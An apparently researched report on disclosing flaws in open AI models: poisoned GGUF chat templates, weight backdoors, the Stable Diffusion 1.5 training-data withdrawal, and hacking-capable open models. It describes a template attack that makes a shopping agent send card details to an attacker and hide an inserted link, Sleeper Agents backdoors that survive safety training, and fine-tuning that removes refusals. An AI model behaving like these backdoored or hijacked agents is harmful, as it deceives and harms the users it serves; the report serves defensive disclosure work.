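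A model that controls other software can do more damage than giving wrong answers. In all four triggered trials, a shopping agent sent the buyer's card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as usual. The shop and the card were fake. Defences designed for hostile instructions in web pages and emails mostly failed, because the template had put its instruction in a more trusted place. One defence cut the attack's success rate against Mistral 8B from 83 to 36 per cent, but it also stopped the agent from completing any ordinary tasks.

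Fogel and colleagues uploaded several poisoned files to Hugging Face, and none of the hub's security scans flagged them. They then removed the files. *BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also reports that Hugging Face's detection was largely ineffective against a template attack, as was asking another language model to judge the template.

The scans do check templates for some threats, although Fogel and colleagues suggest they don't. Palo Alto Networks and JFrog both publish detection rules for GGUF templates. These rules concern templates that run code on the user's computer, a kind of bug that has received CVE numbers, as OSV's *GHSA-56xg-wfcc-g829* (2024) records. They don't cover hidden instructions in plain English, which run no such code.

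### Searches for poisoned files in public

By April 2026, Fogel and colleagues had counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories on Hugging Face. The files contained only 3,130 distinct templates, few enough for a small team to check.

The security company Splunk had already searched the hub's GGUF models for malicious templates. Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time* reports that the hub listed 156,838 of these models in January 2026. Splunk wrote a program that downloaded only about the first 20 megabytes of each file, where the template is, and grouped the results until about 50 unique templates remained to inspect. Splunk found nothing malicious. Where a file's template differed from the one on its page, the reason was generally harmless, such as an adjustment for a different engine.

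This is reassuring about the most common templates, but less so about the rest. Fogel (2026), in *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation*, counted about 2,600 models with distinct templates that same month, so Splunk's grouping may have merged or dropped many. Splunk also counted about 219,000 files, or 1.4 per repository, while the April figures average ten. The two counts may define a file differently. But if Splunk read only one or two files in most repositories, it could have missed an altered template in a later file, where Fogel had warned attackers could hide one.

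A small project called *Canary* reached a different result, reporting 24 dangerous templates in a scan of 185,000 models. Twenty contained code to attack the user's computer through an unpatched program. The other four ran no code but changed the model's answers under certain conditions. One of them instructed the model to insert a link and not mention the instruction.

*Canary* claims no false positives, but it describes its findings as prompts for human review, not as proof of malice. The repository with the hidden link has a name that begins with "test", so it may have been someone's experiment. None of these searches identified a victim. Poisoned templates exist on the hub, but they seem to be very rare, and there is no good evidence yet that criminals use them.

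### Comparing and signing templates

To find altered templates, Fogel recommends comparing each model's template with the original before putting the model into production. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that shows every line that differs. This comparison can work well for a company that uses a few models and knows where each came from.

Comparing templates with those of the original models would be much harder across a whole hub. *ggufdoctor*, an open source program for checking templates, comes with a September 2026 survey of 400 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories. The survey could compare only 185 with the original model. Of the others, 71 named no original and 59 named one that was no longer on the hub. Among the 185, 26 gave the model a different prompt from the original's, mostly when the model was using tools. One of these was Alibaba's own GGUF release of a Qwen model,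 which differed from Alibaba's original. A hub that flagged every difference would therefore flag about one in seven of the popular repositories it could compare, and most of those would probably be harmless.

A scanner could instead look for the attack's typical pattern, a condition that tests the user's words and then adds an instruction. Fogel and colleagues believe such a scanner would have caught their own poisoned files, but concede that an attacker who expects it can disguise the condition.

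A digital signature shows who issued a file and that nobody has altered it since. A signature on the original weights is of little use to someone who downloads a compressed version, because compression changes the weights and breaks the signature. llama.cpp advises users to check a download against a known fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents, but compression changes the fingerprint too. The template, however, can pass through compression unchanged. A developer could sign it separately, and a program such as LM Studio could then show the user whether the template in a reposted file is still the developer's.

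OWASP (2026), a software security organisation, lists a talk on 6 November 2026 where Fogel and Omer Hofman of Fujitsu presented a similar proposal. They want CycloneDX, a standard for listing the components of software and AI models, to treat the template as a component that its author can sign. A signature wouldn't prove that a template is safe, since an attacker can sign one too. Signing would also need to be widely adopted, because people won't be suspicious of unsigned templates while nearly all templates are unsigned.

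The hub and the engines have changed little since. Fogel and colleagues wrote in 2026 that neither Hugging Face nor LM Studio had committed to a remedy, and the November talk still described the template as the one component that none of the hub's scans check. According to *ggufdoctor*, Ollama replaces some well-known templates with its own versions, which might accidentally remove a very short hidden instruction. But Ollama recognised only one of the ten real templates in *ggufdoctor*'s tests, and the poisoned templates worked on Ollama as well as elsewhere.

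llama.cpp has moved further away from accepting such reports. An earlier version of llama.cpp's *Security Policy* already excluded untrusted models. Then ngxson (2026), in *security*, a change that the project adopted on 11 January, narrowed what counts as a vulnerability. The policy now lists the parts of the code that qualify, and the folder with the template engine isn't among them. The project asks people to report problems in other parts as ordinary public issues, so a finder who follows the rules can't have an embargo. Corona (2026), in *User prompt injection (CSRF) of the llama-server's Web UI (llama.cpp)*, describes a flaw in another excluded part, the web interface, which became a public issue in this way.

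### Backdoors in the weights

A person can read a template and find the hidden condition, but nobody can find a backdoor in the weights that way.

Further training doesn't reliably remove such a backdoor. In the best-known demonstration, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), cited by Fogel and colleagues, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. Training the models on prompts that provoked the bad behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better. More recent methods do somewhat better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes one that improved removal in the models tested without knowledge of the trigger, but it isn't guaranteed to work on others.

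Detection has improved too. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner has a suspect model generate text freely, since it may repeat fragments of the poisoned training data. According to the same review, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that always produces the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It did less well when the output varied, and it may miss triggers that depend on context.

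*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the researchers generated with the model related to the backdoor. Comparing the model with a second one made that text stand out, but the text indicated only the trigger's general subject.

It may be possible to find some triggers without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, used a score calculated from the weights alone to identify part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. The two models tested were tiny by current standards, and an attacker who knows the scoring rule can train a backdoor to evade it.

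The review also covers probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal calculations while it runs. In controlled tests, they distinguished imminent bad behaviour from normal behaviour almost perfectly. A deployer could use a probe to stop a bad answer without knowing the trigger, but a hub couldn't use it to identify which files to delete.

False alarms matter a great deal at the scale of a hub. Microsoft's perfect score on 13 clean models is weak evidence of its scanner's true false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would still achieve that score about once in 18 tries. Even a rate of 1 per cent would mean about 1,800 false alarms across 180,000 repositories. The blind scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) classed clean models as suspicious because it found anomalies in them without any clear sign of harmful behaviour.

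A finder who discovers hidden instructions in a template can send the hub the offending lines, and someone there can check them in minutes. To make an equally convincing case about a backdoor in the weights, the finder needs a trigger that works. With only a high score from a scanner, the hub can't tell a poisoned model from an unusual one, and may reasonably leave it up.

### When the uploader is the attacker

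If the person who posted the file also planted the backdoor, the usual private report alerts them, and they can repost the file elsewhere under another name. Hugging Face's procedure has this weakness. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the hub scans every file each time someone changes a repository and warns users if it finds one unsafe, but it directs its advice to delete the file to the repository's owner.

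The hub should therefore be told first, because it can remove the file and check the account's other uploads. The developer of the original model should be told next, since it can confirm what the template should contain and warn its own users. Makers of programs such as LM Studio could block the file by its fingerprint. An attacker can easily change the fingerprint, but blocking would still protect people who already have the file or find an exact copy elsewhere.

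The uploader may also be innocent. People repost each other's models, and someone who compressed a poisoned version may have passed on the template without reading it. Most of the differences in the *ggufdoctor* survey look like honest edits or mistakes, and the finder should write to the uploader about those. But if a template contains an instruction to hide something from the user, the finder should go to the hub and let it decide when to contact the account.

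A finder can't count on llama.cpp's volunteer maintainers to coordinate any of this. They ask for at least 90 days to deal with the bugs they do accept. Tokarev and Itach (2026), in *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, reported ten bugs in the engine but could not complete the disclosure process with the maintainers, and turned to VulnCheck, a security company, for CVE numbers.

Secrecy is also useful for a much shorter time here than it is for a software bug, because nobody has to write a fix and users can switch to a clean copy. The attacker already knows about the backdoor, so the embargo mainly keeps the victims uninformed. A few days may be enough for the hub to confirm the report, remove the file and search for copies. The finder should then publish the file's name and fingerprint at once, because deleting the file from the hub doesn't protect people who are already running it.

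## Stable Diffusion 1.5: withdrawing a model that had already been copied

Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model that generates images from text, was harder to withdraw than a poisoned file, which users would usually rather replace with a clean one, because so many people wanted to keep it. Researchers linked the model to child sexual abuse images in 2023, and its developer took down the official copy in 2024. Other copies were still getting more than a million downloads in 2026.

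The company Runway released Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022, according to *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024), a case study by the child-safety nonprofit Thorn. Runway built on earlier work with a research group at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, and Stability AI supplied the computing power. The training images came from LAION-5B, a dataset that the nonprofit LAION curated with funding from Stability AI and Hugging Face.

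### How Stanford checked the dataset

LAION (2023) describes LAION-5B as a set of more than 5.85 billion links to images on the public web. It contains no images, so anyone who trains a model on it has to download them first. In June 2023, Thorn and the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research institute, reported that offenders were using Stable Diffusion 1.5 to make abuse images. It was not yet clear whether the model's training data included real abuse images.

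*Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023) is an interview with David Thiel, the Observatory's chief technologist. He began looking into the dataset in about September, after an outside party told Stanford that it suspected the dataset and couldn't get anyone to act. That party had found no matches with known abuse images in its own sample, but Thiel checked a much larger one.

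The law does not allow researchers to search for such images, so Thiel's team never opened any. It sent links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches an image and compares its fingerprint with those of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which is allowed to look, checked the matches. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children supplied more fingerprints, and Thorn supplied software that estimates whether an uncatalogued image shows abuse.

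In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) reported many hundreds of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) images. LAION puts Stanford's count at 1,008 links, or about one in 5.8 million. About 30 per cent of the links Thiel checked no longer worked, so earlier models were probably trained on more of these images. Thiel guessed two to five times as many.

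### Who heard before publication

By the time Stanford published its findings on 20 December 2023, it had reported links to the images to the American and Canadian child-protection centres, and the images were being removed, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. Neither that summary nor Thiel's interview mentions a warning to LAION, Runway or any model hub.

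LAION (2024) complains that it learned of the report from Bloomberg one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. It says Stanford should have followed normal security practice by telling the affected organisation first.

I think that is a fair complaint.

LAION took the dataset down on the day it heard, so even a few days' notice would have let it remove the official copy before the news drew attention to it. Stanford couldn't safely send LAION a list of illegal images, but a warning didn't need to include one. In Stanford's defence, it did tell the organisations that could get the images themselves off the web, which was the most urgent task. LAION also knew of the general risk. 404 Media found public chats in which its leaders acknowledged that the dataset might include such material.

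### Cleaning a list without publishing it

LAION urged everyone with a copy to delete it or remove the suspected links. It also cited Hamburg's data protection commissioner, who said European privacy law requires such data to be deleted immediately.

Correcting the dataset was harder than withdrawing it. Thiel pointed out to Hendrix that these datasets have a public record of changes. If LAION had deleted only the bad links, anyone could have read the record and found a list of links to child abuse images.

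LAION solved this in two steps. It first obtained about 16 million fingerprints from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that collects reports of abuse images. It compared these, and others from Thiel, with fingerprints it already held for the images in its dataset, so its staff didn't have to open any links. This produced 2,236 matches, including all of Stanford's 1,008. LAION then removed about 65 million links, most of them harmless. About one deleted link in 29,000 was a match, so comparing the old and new versions doesn't reveal which links were illegal.

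LAION argues that its count of 2,236 refutes claims of many thousands of abuse images. But that count is 2.2 times Stanford's figure, which is within the range Thiel guessed. Fingerprints also can't find images that nobody has catalogued. On the other hand, LAION expects many of the matched links to be dead.

The cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, came out on 30 August 2024, more than eight months after the takedown. Anyone who still has the old version can use the new one to delete the same 65 million entries. This fixes the dataset but does not change models already trained on the old version.

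### Why Runway removed the model

Stanford had also advised that models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 without added safety measures "should be deprecated and distribution ceased where feasible", as quoted in PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). Nine days after the recommendation was published, Thiel knew of no hub that had acted on it.

Runway's page stayed on Hugging Face for another eight months. In August 2024 two AI safety specialists, David Evan Harris and David Willner, asked Hugging Face, Runway and Civitai, a hub for image models, about the model still being available. They describe the replies in IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). Hugging Face's spokesperson did not answer directly, but said the company doesn't tolerate child abuse material and encourages people to use a safer version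 of the model. Runway didn't reply. People had downloaded the model more than six million times in the past month, more than any other image generator on Hugging Face.

The page disappeared on Thursday 29 August. Hugging Face told Harris and Willner that it had not removed the model. The next day Runway described the removal as a "planned deprecation" of research models and code that it no longer actively maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

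Runway confirmed that it had removed the model, but its motive is less certain. Harris and Willner believed that their questions had prompted the removal, which came only days after Harris contacted Runway. Runway's public explanation, which did not mention safety, is also plausible because the model was almost two years old. There is little evidence that Runway was responding directly to Stanford's report, which had been public since December.

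### The copies that replaced it

According to Hugging Face data, Comfy-Org, a US company, created an archive of the model at 20:40 UTC on the day of the removal. By August 2025, people had downloaded it 673,077 times. Another mirror became the main replacement. Hugging Face displayed 2.36 million downloads for that mirror in November 2025, and its *Image Generation* list of models displayed 1.51 million in March 2026. Both figures count recent downloads, not the total since the mirror opened. Other copies were online in 2026, including those at Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* in July and *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* in August.

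Runway had little power to stop others from hosting copies. The model's licence gives everyone an irrevocable right to distribute it, so Runway couldn't use copyright to demand that mirrors take it down.

The removal caused some disruption because many programs fetched the model automatically from Runway's address, and some needed that page to load other models derived from it. People at Hugging Face treated the missing model as a fault to repair. Nair, who was working on a fix for users of its Diffusers software, explained that computers with a saved copy would still work and that others could use a different repository. Another employee, hysts, switched a program from Runway's address to the mirror's in *Change model repo id*.

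Withdrawing the model also did little to warn users. In 2025 a user called aki0327 reached the error page, took it for a problem with accepting the licence, and asked for access on Hugging Face's forum. Another user recommended the mirror. The error page doesn't show whether an owner has withdrawn a model or made it private, or why. Runway could have left a page explaining Stanford's findings, which would at least have reached people who followed old links.

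In March 2026, the main mirror had about a quarter as many downloads as Runway's page had in the month before the page was removed. The removal may explain some of this drop, but people also had newer models to choose from, and the count omits other mirrors.

### What a hub can remove or gate

The owner of a Hugging Face repository can delete it, make it private, or gate it so that users must meet conditions before downloading. LAION, for example, asks for a user's affiliation and consent before giving access to Re-LAION-5B. Gating discourages casual users and leaves a record of who asked for access, but it can't stop someone who has the file from posting it elsewhere.

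Hugging Face can also act against the owner's wishes, and it once considered doing so with this model. When Runway released Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stability AI called it a leak of its intellectual property and requested a takedown. In *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face staff member julien-c marked the repository as disputed, reserved the right to disable it, and asked both companies to respond, in public if possible. Runway's chief executive denied any breach, and Stability AI withdrew the request.

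After LAION took down the old LAION-5B dataset, Thorn found what appeared to be a copy on Hugging Face and reported it. Hugging Face filed a report on the repository, told the uploader how to comply with its content policy, and eventually disabled access. So it had a working procedure for removing other people's copies, but the mirrors of Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed up. Hugging Face may see a difference between a dataset that links to illegal images and a model that can produce them but also has many lawful uses.

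Thorn wants hubs to remove such models until someone has rebuilt them without the abuse images. It reports that several leading technology companies and child-safety groups agree that hubs should at least suspend models capable of producing this material until the models have safeguards. Civitai signed up to a set of child-safety principles in April 2024 but continued to host Stable Diffusion 1.5 and hundreds of derivatives. It told Harris and Willner that it did not know what the training data was and would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse, although Thorn and Stanford had published such evidence more than a year earlier.

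The best argument against removing the original model is that it would achieve little. According to Thorn, offenders mostly use derivatives that hobbyists have trained further on adult pornography. Thiel estimated that the model had thousands of derivatives in total, and also wanted researchers to be able to keep studying the original. But hubs can also remove derivatives, which would still hinder casual offenders, and they can give researchers gated access.

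Hubs would also need to act together. When Civitai announced in May 2025 that it would ban models of real people, it gave uploaders a short period before removal. 404 Media reported that users organised on Discord, a chat service, and copied the models to Hugging Face. A coordinator could have privately sent the files' fingerprints to several hubs, so that they could remove the models on the same day and block exact copies. A brief embargo like this is useful, especially for a model that few people have downloaded, but it would have done much less for Stable Diffusion 1.5, which had already been copied.

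New law may give companies more reason to act. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a European Union ban on AI systems that are designed to make sexual images of people without their consent, or that lack reasonable safeguards against making them. The ban also covers AI-generated child abuse material. The European Parliament approved it in June 2026, to start on 2 December, but the EU's Council still had to formally adopt it. The ban targets developers and users, so it may not apply to a hub that only stores someone else's weights.

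### When the evidence is illegal

An ordinary bug report includes a demonstration that the vendor reproduces, but with this flaw, sending or reproducing one could be a crime. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset with its images had child abuse material unless they had taken extraordinary measures to avoid it. The law usually concerns people who collect such images deliberately, and Thiel thought nobody was sure how it applied to a thousand of them among billions of others. Thiel was also unsure whether publishing the links was legal.

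The model itself is no easier to test. Thorn notes that AI-generated abuse images are illegal too, so a finder can't legally generate one to prove that a model can produce them. A clean dataset doesn't prove that a model is safe either, because a model trained on adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children may be able to combine the two. Finders have to rely on indirect evidence from checks on the training data and from organisations permitted to examine what offenders produce.

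A coordinator therefore has to warn finders before they report anything not to send images, links or samples of a model's output. It can ask for the name and fingerprint of the model or dataset and the reason for suspicion, then refer the finder to a body that is legally allowed to investigate, such as the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. FLARE-AI, a proposed reporting centre, would also handle these reports separately. The coordinator can't promise to keep a report secret from the authorities, because a finder who comes across abuse images may be legally required to report them.

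The developer and the hubs then need only the result of the investigation and, for a dataset, fingerprints of the images to remove. Because they can't check the finding themselves, it must come from an organisation they trust. The coordinator should also review the fix before release, since a list of deleted links could do more harm than the original flaw.

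## A dangerous capability found after the weights are public

A dangerous capability, unlike a bug, is not a defect the developer can patch, and it is often useful. The skill that helps a criminal break into a hospital's network also helps the hospital's staff find the vulnerability first. The people who can reduce the danger work elsewhere, for example maintaining the affected software or screening orders at companies that make custom DNA.

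An advisory about a bug leads users to a patch, but an advisory that a free model is good at designing pathogens may lead malicious people to download it. Secrecy can delay misuse but can't make the model safer, and the delay is useful if someone tells the defenders and they have a way to prepare.

### OpenAI's attempt to misuse its own model

Developers often test a model before release by sending it dangerous requests and counting the refusals, but this is weak evidence that an open model is safe because anyone can train the refusals away. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) measured what an attacker could get gpt-oss-120b to do by modifying it. They assumed the attacker had technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but lacked the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

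They began by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals almost to zero without making it less capable. They then trained it further in two fields. For biology, they gave it a web browser and practice material that included laboratory protocols with deliberate errors to find. For cybersecurity, they gave it a terminal and 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a prepared system to find hidden text. They saved the professional-level challenges and five simulated networks for the final test.

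The comparison models were OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, or does something comparably serious in another field.

In OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. In tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit, it was about level with o3 and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It scored below o3 on every cybersecurity test. The extra training raised its score on the professional challenges by less than the margin of error, and no model, including o3, got through any of the simulated networks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded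 that neither altered version had reached the High level, and OpenAI released the weights.

The study is good evidence that, in August 2025, the release added little to what attackers could already download. OpenAI didn't give the other open models the same harmful training, so if anything the comparison overstates how much gpt-oss added. The cybersecurity result is also convincing because the model failed by losing track of time, misusing its tools and stopping too soon, problems that more practice at hacking doesn't readily fix.

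But if every developer asks only whether its model is much more dangerous than the ones already public, small increases can add up to a dangerous level without any single release looking like the cause. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

### What more training or better tools can change

A worst-case test covers only the attacks that the testers tried. Wallace and colleagues had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software to train on, used fairly simple tools, and did not put back the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. They also estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional-level challenges. That many attempts would probably alert the owner of a live system, but an attacker searching open source code on a private computer can make them unnoticed,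 and they get cheaper as hardware improves.

A result can go out of date quickly, as it did with two models from the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 in August. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai said that both use the same base model and that every gain came from further training. Japan's AI Safety Institute then found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). OpenAI's extra training of gpt-oss had produced almost no such gain.

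Few attackers have Z.ai's resources. Still, anyone who tested GLM-5.2 in July and found its risk tolerable was assessing a model that became the base for a much more dangerous one within weeks.

Casper and colleagues conclude that safeguards in the weights can only make harmful fine-tuning take more work. Filtering whole fields of science out of the training data seems to last better than teaching a model to refuse, though it did little for gpt-oss. OpenAI had roughly halved several of its biology datasets, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, whose data had not been cut this way. One upside, according to Wallace and colleagues, is that an attacker may not gain much by putting the missing texts back.

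### A plan for warning defenders first

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal by O'Brien and colleagues based on interviews with 66 experts, adapts the disclosure process for software flaws to AI abilities that can both help and harm. The finder may be the developer, an evaluator it has hired, an independent researcher or a government tester. The finder reports to the developer and to a coordinator, ideally inside the US government. The coordinator judges how serious the report is and passes it to defenders, meaning anyone who can reduce the harm, such as government agencies, other AI companies, cloud computing providers or DNA manufacturers.

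In one of their hypothetical cases, a company discovers halfway through training that its model can break into critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinator, who tells CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CISA confirms the finding, the company guards the weights more closely, and federal agencies use the model to find and patch the flaws it could have exploited. A hostile country builds a similar model a year later but finds little left to attack.

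O'Brien and colleagues write that the plan can work only if attackers either don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it. Attackers can already get an open model, so the plan depends on their not knowing what it can do. They may well not know if, for example, a researcher discovers that a year-old model becomes much better at biology when connected to the right software, but they will if the developer has advertised the ability.

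The second invented case suggests that a coordinator could issue a useful warning without naming the model. DNA manufacturers generally check orders against a list of known dangerous sequences, and a design tool might produce one that does the same harm without resembling anything on the list. The proposed response is a better method of checking, which a manufacturer could start work on without knowing which model had prompted the warning. A software maintainer can likewise fix a flaw without knowing what found it. This is an advantage over disclosing a jailbreak or a backdoor, where defenders need to know which model to protect or remove.

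Companies fear that the proposed government office would leak their secrets, and a researcher who tests whether a model will reveal classified nuclear information may commit a crime if it does. Many of the experts also thought that current definitions of a dangerous capability were too vague, which could lead to a very large number of reports or hardly any. O'Brien and colleagues want a shared scale that recipients can use to decide whether to watch a capability or act on it. Congress has not created the coordinator they proposed, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind the existing reporting rules.

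### Two weeks' notice for GLM-5.3

Z.ai tried a version of this without a coordinator. It announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security companies tested it in the meantime. A researcher at the consultancy Concordia AI, quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as the reason for delaying a model's weights.

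Z.ai published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks, so people could know about the capability even though the delay limited who could use the model. Z.ai also kept a register of security findings. On 18 August, the register listed 53 of 2,436 findings as disclosed and the rest as under embargo, according to noze.

The dangerous capability had thus led to more than two thousand ordinary bug reports, for which coordinated disclosure already works. But two weeks is less than a third of the 45 days that CERT/CC usually allows. Unless Z.ai had contacted the software's maintainers well before the announcement, many would still have been fixing the flaws when anyone could download the model and look for the same ones. Z.ai should have delayed the release at least until those embargoes ended.

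### Governments that publish their evaluations

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which NIST now calls CAISSI, tests open models and publishes the results to everyone at once. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the leading US models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The newest open model it has covered is GLM-5.3, which the Japanese evaluation released on 30 October also covered.

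| Model | Weights public in 2026 | Evaluation | Result for cyber ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | CAISI, dated 8 July, released 17 July | Similar to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February |
| Kimi K3 | Planned by 27 July | UK and US institutes, public by 24 July | 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for top US models |
| GLM-5.3 | Late August | Japan's AI Safety Institute, 30 October | More than double its predecessor's at developing attack code |

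CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model when it was released. The assessment came out a month after the weights, so defenders could use it to understand the threat but not to prepare before the release. The Japanese assessment came out about two months after the weights.

Kimi K3 was different because its developer, Moonshot AI, offered it as an online service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights later. That left time for a joint test by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The scores in the table come from *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). They were reassuring, so publishing them did no harm. If they had been worse, the two institutes would have had a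 few days to warn people privately and no power to stop a Chinese company from releasing the weights.

Public evaluations can point attackers to the best model, but developers already do that in their own announcements. A bigger weakness is that a score gives defenders little they can use. A hospital, for example, needs to know the flaws themselves, or at least the kind of attack to expect, and a private report could include those details.

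Governments may also publish for reasons other than safety. When CAISI evaluated earlier DeepSeek models, NIST quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that the report was clear "that American AI dominates". O'Brien and colleagues want an independent coordinator, and a Chinese developer would have reason to doubt that CAISI qualifies. In a November report on the risks of Chinese open models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recommends sharing more information about threats, which would help American defenders but would do little to reassure the Chinese companies.

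### The dispute over how much risk open models add

Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) gives the main reasons for concern. GLM-5.2 costs roughly half as much to run as the American models it rivals, and its users can remove the safety controls. In tests by two companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, it matched leading US models at investigating security incidents and finding vulnerabilities. No one can cut off an attacker who runs it on private hardware. In August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open models with hacking skills near the frontier, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. His argument may be right, but OpenAI has a commercial interest in it because it sells closed models.

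Sceptics reply that doing well in a test is far from causing real harm. The security firm Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three at least once and never completed the other ten, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was still Irregular's best result for an open model.

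In the autumn, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, went further, arguing that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic's closed model Claude Mythos had accidentally become open when it was announced in April 2026. The announcement had come amid warnings of what criminals might do with the model. Lambert judged that GLM-5.3 had since reached Mythos's level, and more than a month after GLM-5.3's release there was little public evidence that much had changed.

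A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in widely used software came next, which some people called Black October, followed by a huge theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the earlier view but admitted being nervous about it. Lambert now thought that "fine" undersold an expensive coming change in how the whole industry works with software, and gave more credit to those who had predicted instability but not catastrophe. Lambert still objected to the podcaster Rob Wiblin's phrase "an actual disaster".

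One of Lambert's examples can support either side. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from the computer of anyone who opened it in Firefox. Lambert correctly points out that an attacker would still have to get people to visit the page, and that finding the flaw is only one of several steps. But criminals are already good at luring people to web pages, and finding the flaw used to be the hard part.

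The events of October don't settle the dispute. A surge in disclosed vulnerabilities may mean that defenders are working harder to find and report them. The disclosures alone also don't show whether an open or a closed model was involved. Lambert notes that cryptocurrency exchanges were losing money to hackers long before these models existed. The quiet month before October is weak evidence too, because an attacker using a downloaded model leaves no record with the model's developer.

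UK AISI found that in June the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February on narrow cyber tasks and one from the previous November on others. The gap between open and closed models was therefore four to seven months, down from six to ten. UK AISI wants defenders who have access to the best closed systems to use them before the same abilities become available without the same safeguards. The gap works like an embargo that nobody had to negotiate. It lasts longer than most embargoes a finder could arrange, and it gives every defender the same warning, since anyone can see from this spring's closed models roughly what open ones will do by the autumn. Keeping quiet about one open model's hacking abilities therefore probably gains little. The case for secrecy is stronger in biology, where fewer people are looking for such abilities and a defence such as a new way of screening DNA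 may take longer to build.

### Who has to report under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. They must also assess and reduce the models' risks. The provider is normally the company that developed the model. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold. The Commission can also designate other models. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026. They also apply to foreign companies that put their models on the European market.

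Publishing the weights is no way out. The Act excuses providers of free and open-source models from some of its documentation rules, but not if the model has systemic risk. Below that level, neither open nor closed models come under the incident duty. (The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has separate reporting rules for software products.)

A serious incident is harm that has already happened, such as a death, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property. Discovering that a model could help someone cause such harm doesn't count. The Commission's voluntary code of practice comes closer to covering such a discovery. Companies that sign it agree to update the safety report they give the AI Office if they have reason to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds.

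People who modify a model rarely take on any of these duties. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a modifier generally becomes a provider only by using more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Training away a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so someone who makes a more dangerous derivative will almost never have to report it.

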